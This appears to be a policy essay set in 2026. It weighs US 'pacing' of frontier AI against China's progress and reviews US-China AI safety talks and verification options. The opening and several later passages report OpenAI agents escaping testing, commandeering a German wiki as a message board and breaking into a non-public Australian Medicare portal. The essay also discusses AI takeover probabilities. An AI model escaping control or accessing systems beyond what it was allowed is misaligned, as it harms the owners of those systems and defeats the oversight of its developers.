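Parrack thinks pacing might cause no overall delay, because accidents also slow companies down. Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, summarises the argument as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. During the summer, its agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and got into a non-public Australian portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents.

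Pacing can save only a limited amount of time. Suppose a company working at full speed loses two months a year to accidents and gets ten months of research done. If it avoided every accident, it would get 10.8 months done at 90% of full speed, but only 9.6 at 80%. Pacing could make up for the lost speed if it slowed research by less than a sixth and prevented nearly all the setbacks. A company that halved its speed would lose far more time than OpenAI has lost to accidents.

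An accident at one company also does not necessarily slow the whole country. While OpenAI dealt with its escaped agents, Anthropic had the best public model, so the American lead did not depend on OpenAI's schedule. That would change if an accident were bad enough for the government to stop every company.

### Pooling, smuggling and copying

Parrack raises the possibility that China could pool its compute while the United States could not, which could greatly change his estimate. If his typical Chinese developer has a third of China's AI compute, a national project that pooled all of it would have three times as much. The leading American company's compute advantage would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times, and its research would be only 8% faster. If the Chinese developer has a quarter of the total, the pooled project would have more compute than the American company.

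China would find it hard to pool all its chips, because they are spread across many regions and companies, and Chinese AI services would have to shut down. The United States would have much more to pool if its government chose to, though it would first have to deal with several private companies and their legal objections. A pooled Chinese project would threaten the American lead even if nobody in America slowed down. That threat is a reason to make any limit on American research easy to relax if China starts to concentrate its chips.

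If export controls failed, the American advantage would shrink more gradually. Suppose smuggled and rented chips gave Chinese developers twice as much compute as Parrack assumes. The compute ratio between American and Chinese companies would fall from 3.5 to 1.75, and the American advantage in research speed from 1.9 to 1.3. An American company would then need 29% of its compute, rather than 14%, to keep up with a Chinese rival. That would still leave room for some pacing, but much less.

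This is why Amodei supports the three chip bills in Congress while calling for a slowdown. Mowshowitz summarises Amodei's answer on China as saying that the United States has other ways to restrain Chinese developers and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But enforcement may be weaker than Amodei wants. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* predicts that American policy will end up somewhere between strict enforcement and a transactional approach to China.

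*How to pace the US frontier* notes that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. *America First*, a 2026 essay on whether the United States could pace AI alone, goes further. It suggests that if Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing American models might be enough to slow progress worldwide without a treaty.

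The essay calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from public American models. That measurement would be more useful to this debate than another estimate of the gap in months. Anthropic says Chinese developers have come close to American models only because of their talent, loopholes in the export controls and large-scale distillation. It is arguing for stricter controls, but if it is right about distillation, pacing would also reduce the American lead less than opponents of pacing fear.

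Once Chinese developers reached the American frontier, copying would stop helping them, and they would have to advance by themselves with less compute. However, Epoch AI notes that catching up can make it easier to leap ahead later. Theft is more dangerous than copying from public models, because a company can keep its best model private and still have the weights stolen. Parrack hopes developers would use the time gained by pacing to improve their security.

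### Could a short delay be decisive?

Opponents of pacing worry most about recursive self-improvement. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, compares AI with the nuclear arms race. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, he writes, the United States could have built more of them. But he quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who warns that AI can improve so fast that once a country falls behind, "it's impossible for you to ever catch up".

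A delay that is harmless in 2026 could become decisive a few years later if AI progress speeds up. Suppose one country is 12 weeks ahead and AI doubles in ability, by some measure, every six months. The leader's AI is then about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If AI doubled every two weeks, the leader's AI would be 64 times as capable with the same lead.

But Brose's argument would be decisive only if the United States fell behind, and slowing to China's pace would not cause that. Recursive self-improvement should also favour the country with more chips, since the AI systems doing the research run on them. Parrack expects the American compute advantage to become more valuable as AI does more of the research. Brose's argument is much stronger against a complete stop, or against a slowdown by a government that did not know how fast China was moving.

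The same acceleration leaves people less time to notice that something has gone wrong. The AI Futures Project would therefore save most of the delay for late in the process, when the danger is greatest and AI can help with safety research. That is also when Brose would least want the United States to slow down. They agree about how fast AI might improve by then but disagree about whether China or the AI itself would be the greater threat.

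Some supporters of pacing AI development admit that staying ahead of China limits how safe that development can be. As an illustration, the AI Futures Project supposes that full-speed development carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Strict American rules might cut that to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. The numbers are guesses, but few people would accept a 40% chance of losing control of the world to keep the lead.

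In *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project says he believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as it had to. Lifland and Brose agree that the American lead is too short for a long slowdown, though they want opposite policies.

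### Ending a slowdown

A pause might also be hard to end. Once officials have declared AI too dangerous to improve, someone has to declare it safe again and take the blame if that is wrong. A pause could even make resuming development more dangerous. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might stockpile training data and that human engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. Models might then improve suddenly when training resumed.

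Rules that expire automatically avoid much of this problem. Under Amodei's proposal, a company could use its new model for research after 60 to 90 days without anyone having to certify that AI had become safe. The nine-month age limit would work similarly, because every model eventually becomes old enough. A risk cap has no end date, so a company could be stuck for years if assessors kept finding its work too dangerous. That might be the right result, but it would worry anyone concerned about China catching up.

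The AI Futures Project's proposal would let the government relax its risk limit if China sped up, and match China if China adopted similar rules. This would make a slowdown easier to end, even for a bad reason. American officials have overestimated a rival's progress before, and companies that wanted to go faster would have an incentive to supply alarming reports about Chinese models. Officials would need to decide beforehand what evidence of Chinese progress would justify speeding up.

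### Two appeals to the same lead

Supporters and opponents of pacing both say they are protecting the American lead. Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Thiessen thinks that slowing down would give Beijing the advantage. Amodei may have little choice but to argue this way, since he needs the support of officials who want to win. But this argument makes his case for caution depend on estimates of the lead, so a single impressive Chinese model could undermine it.

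In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei has not shown that a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's position, because if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, it is not obvious that the United States would still control it.

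How much pacing would reduce the American lead also depends on how the lead is measured. The lead is only a few months if measured by the quality of the best model, so almost any slowdown puts it at risk. In compute, it is several years, and pacing research would hardly affect it. Sacks measures the lead by market share, which pacing might even increase at first, because companies could move chips from research to serving customers. Pacing would start to hurt if a Chinese developer released a better model and those customers began to switch.

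## Does talk of a race prevent the United States and China from cooperating on safety?

A slowdown in AI development that outlasted the American lead would need China's agreement. Talk of a race has not stopped the two governments from discussing AI safety. In 2026 they set up a regular dialogue and agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. But neither has accepted any limit on what it builds, and the language of competition probably makes such a limit harder to negotiate.

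### Why rivals distrust good proposals

People tend to think less of an offer when it comes from an opponent, a tendency psychologists call reactive devaluation. In the 1980s, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. Of those told the plan came from Ronald Reagan, 90% thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly, compared with 44% of those told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

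Discounting a rival's proposal can also be reasonable. Suppose a Chinese official believes that half of American policymakers fear AI and half mainly want to hold China back. The official expects 80% of the first group to propose a joint slowdown, but only 20% of the second. If an American policymaker proposes one, the official should think it 80% likely that the policymaker fears AI. That probability is only 50% if years of race talk have convinced the official that 80% of American policymakers mainly want to hold China back. It drops to 20% if the official also decides that the second group would propose a slowdown as often as the first, because a slowdown would preserve the American lead.

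The numbers are invented, but the last step matters most. A proposal is convincing only if someone who wanted to contain China would be unlikely to make it.

Hostile language can also weaken people who argue for caution in their own country. A Chinese researcher who wants stricter testing has to answer colleagues who say that the Americans are dropping their rules to win. The most direct evidence is a remark reported from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that the White House's AI Action Plan, published three days before the conference opened, had made it harder to advocate safeguards in China.

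This is one secondhand remark. The plan also combined talk of dominance with deregulation, and either could have caused the difficulty. The Chinese government kept adding AI rules afterwards, but those rules barely cover frontier risks. If the plan weakened Chinese advocates of caution, the effect is more likely to appear in the debate over those risks.

### Chinese reactions to the September proposals

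When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, leaders in both countries initially suspected that it would help the other side, though it could not have given each country an advantage over the other. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to give the United States one.

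The Chinese government's statement was milder than much of the coverage. On 14 September, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security. Guo answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper AI governance. *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), from the nationalist Chinese news site Guancha, presented his answer as a rebuttal of the call to slow down. But in the words quoted, Guo rejects hostility and does not mention the speed of development.

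State media went further. In *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), *Global Times*, a combative newspaper owned by the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, saw an "ulterior motive" in those calls. It pointed out that Amodei's essay appeared the day after Anthropic's plans for a huge share sale became public, and that the company was still buying enormous amounts of computing power. It also quoted David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture.

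Two days earlier, in the same newspaper, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) had argued that Americans who wanted to slow down and Americans who refused to were both trying to contain China. This argument implies that no American position on the speed of AI could be taken as sincere.

The researchers quoted in these articles made different arguments. Liu Dian of Fudan University said that audits and compliance rules would burden latecomers more than established companies, an objection that many American critics share. Liang Huaixin of the University of International Business and Economics saw a desire to consolidate "technological hegemony". Zhou Mi, who works at a trade research academy, blamed American zero-sum thinking but also called for the major economies to coordinate. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted that "no company will actually slow down".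 That prediction already looks too strong, because Anthropic has since delayed training its next model and paused general releases.

*Global Times* chose whom to quote, so these interviews are a poor guide to what Chinese AI scientists think. Some have taken a very different position. In Shanghai in July 2025, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, joined Geoffrey Hinton and other Western scientists in calling for international red lines on AI behaviour that governments could verify.

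It is hard to say how much of the suspicion came from language. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger", but he also asked for tighter chip controls and measures against distillation. Even if he had used friendlier words, he would still have been asking China to slow down while it had far fewer chips.

### Talks between rivals

Biden's officials met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials defended the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good argument for cooperation to make to Americans who want to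 win the race, but a Chinese official who reads it may become less willing to speak freely.

Some Americans wanted the talks to cover more than testing and information. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, published by the Center for American Progress on 10 September 2026, urged both governments to discuss pacing and agree on a definition of urgent safety concerns. A week later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was willing to discuss shared risks, including those from open-weight models, although the administration had just rejected the calls for a slowdown.

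Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first session, in New York (CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). China's Commerce Ministry placed it under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The commentator Wang Zhiyuan notes on the Chinese website Huxiu that American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation on 8 September, but the Chinese delegation still came. According to Wang, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip controls were not on the agenda. Both governments could therefore discuss accidents without first settling their largest dispute.

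After Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced on 26 September that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a channel for "SI incidents". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". China's State Council confirmed the dialogue and the channel but wrote "AI" throughout, which suggests that Beijing did not consider itself bound by the new term.

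Neither announcement defined an incident. In November, Bessent said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that officials have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. An agent that escapes from a laboratory and attacks foreign computers would seem to qualify. It is less clear whether a company would have to report an escape it contained within an hour.

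Military mistakes are another gap. Wang recounts a CNN report of 18 September that an American intelligence analyst had used a chatbot that spring to examine a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot's output wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components bound for Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed the error.

Wang thinks the incident led to the channel, because the New York talks began two days after CNN's report. But the governments had agreed to a dialogue in May, and neither has linked the channel to the ship. It is also unclear which line the Americans would have used in such a case, because the two militaries were to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

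### After the announcement

On 28 September, Guo said China was willing to continue the talks, though he described the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, then set out an ambitious agenda for November. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* said the two sides should define major risks, agree which incidents to report and how quickly, and decide what to do if one side failed to report. It also mentioned models that escape human control. This was not an official negotiating position, but the account cited someone involved in China's negotiations, who said there had been too little time to discuss specifics in September.

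Bessent's agenda overlapped with this one. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. It also reports that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This is the clearest evidence that the language of leadership limits cooperation, but it is only Trump's stated reason, and he had opposed most AI regulation for other reasons too.

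New disputes followed within days. On 16 November, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. The same day, a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, objected to drawing ideological lines or forming closed and exclusive groups, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026).

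Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where they were warm in public but left their disputes over chips unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Its caption still described the dialogue as planned for November. By 5 December, neither government seemed to have announced an outcome from the dialogue or said that the incident channel was working. The two presidents are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami this month.

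### Chinese safety rules

The Chinese government regulates AI companies more than the American federal government does. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) describes mandatory registration and testing of models, labels for AI-generated content, strict rules for companion chatbots and emerging safeguards for AI agents. He calls this the world's most extensive and detailed set of AI rules and says it did not dramatically slow innovation.

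The Chinese government first regulated AI to control information, and its tests reflect this. A 2024 technical standard for AI services listed 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and violations of business secrecy. Developers had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and their models had to refuse at least 95% of the questions that called for a refusal. A model could meet these requirements without anyone testing whether it could help design a pathogen or evade its operators.

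Registration also applies mainly to services offered to the public. OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was testing them, so a similar accident at a Chinese laboratory might fall outside the registration rules, although cybersecurity law could still apply. An incident channel would be of limited use if the Chinese government did not hear about such accidents itself.

Chinese officials have paid more attention to frontier risks since 2025. That September, they published a second version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns about loss of human control and about AI that helps people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The framework is guidance rather than law. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks but does not specify a capability level at which a developer must stop.

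Companies' safety practices are uneven. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, promised to test their models for dangers and be more open about safety. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a detailed framework for frontier risks in July 2025. But the Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy group, gave Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu grades in the D range in its winter 2025 AI Safety Index. Meta and xAI also received grades in that range, which suggests that carelessness is not a national trait. The index relies heavily on what companies publish, so it may underrate safety work that Chinese companies do privately.

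### Safety in parallel

Sheehan's proposal, "AI safety in parallel", would require little of either government. Each would reduce the risks from its own AI for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. They would also share methods of testing for dangerous capabilities and warnings about new threats, either in official talks or through unofficial meetings of experts. Both could draw on their experience, the Americans in frontier safety research and the Chinese in running a national system of registration and testing.

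Some safety methods also make models more capable. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. If a technical exchange seemed too risky, officials could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

The proposal does not require either side to trust the other's promises. If Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously, Americans can ask how they test for it and judge from the detail of the answers whether the officials have thought about it. Sheehan calls this confidence in the other side's understanding rather than its intentions. Such confidence might correct each country's belief that the other is sacrificing all safety to win, which would make each less inclined to do the same.

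Sharing safety methods in this way has a Cold War precedent. In 1962, the Pentagon official John McNaughton publicly described the locks that prevented unauthorised use of American nuclear weapons, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt similar ones. But in the 1990s, China reportedly asked for help with such locks, and the Clinton administration refused because the details could have revealed too much about American weapons. Governments would face the same difficulty in sharing an AI test that also showed how to build the dangerous capability it tested for.

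Parallel action works best for precautions that a country would want even if its rival ignored them, such as better monitoring of models during tests. It cannot lead to a long pause that each side would accept only if the other paused too. Sheehan acknowledges that his approach may not be enough. He also opposes trading chips for Chinese safety measures, because he thinks a government that acts only as a concession will act half-heartedly. His argument is persuasive for research, which depends on effort, but less so for a limit on large training runs, because inspectors could verify compliance regardless of the government's motives.

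### A limit that both sides can check

The two countries might negotiate a cap on the compute used in training or a ban on certain uses of AI in AI research. Inspectors could count chips, monitor data centres' power use and check records of how the chips had been used. Neither side would need to believe the other's promises, but each would have to give inspectors access to some of its most valuable facilities and trust them not to steal secrets.

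The inspectors would also have to work quickly. Suppose they need eight weeks to discover that a country has broken the agreement. In that time, the cheater's models improve by about 24% if AI doubles in ability every six months, but become 16 times as capable if it doubles every two weeks. Inspections that are good enough in 2026 might therefore be useless during rapid recursive self-improvement, when a limit would matter most.

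Hostile language affects this proposal more than Sheehan's. Legislators who regard the rival as an enemy will demand more intrusive inspections, while the rival will see more reason to suspect spying. Cold War governments had the same problem and solved it for some weapons but not others.

| Agreement | What it did | How each side could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Linked Washington and Moscow directly | No check needed | Leaders used it during the 1967 Middle East war |
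| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Each side's own sensors | Testing continued underground |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Set rules for ships and aircraft operating close together | Crews could see violations, and the navies met every year | The navies had fewer dangerous encounters |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Banned biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme |
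| INF Treaty, 1987 | Eliminated ground-launched missiles of medium range | Inspectors visited bases and factories | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, but the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |

The incident channel most resembles the hotline and the agreement on incidents at sea. Washington and Moscow agreed to both while they were building more nuclear weapons, because each wanted to avoid an accidental war. A ban on dangerous AI research would be more like the Biological Weapons Convention, since researchers can do forbidden work in ordinary buildings. Limits on large data centres would be easier to verify, but developers could still use their permitted chips more efficiently.

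The history of the INF Treaty also suggests that harsh language does not always prevent an agreement. Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983. Soviet negotiators stayed at the talks until that November, when they walked out as new American missiles began arriving in Europe. The two governments signed the treaty four years later. Gorbachev had come to power by then, so the treaty does not show that such speeches are harmless, but the missiles disrupted the talks more than the speech did.

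China has cut off talks in response to American actions. It suspended several military and climate dialogues after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. In February 2023, its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms-control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. A dispute over Taiwan or chips could therefore close the AI channel more easily than another speech about dominance, perhaps just when one side had an incident to report.

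The Soviet Union accepted limits on long-range missiles in 1972, once it had roughly caught up with the United States. China has refused to join talks on limiting nuclear weapons, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than America's or Russia's. China would have the same reason to refuse a cap that preserved the American advantage in compute. It might more readily accept equal ceilings on the size of training runs, but these would require American companies to give up more of their advantage.
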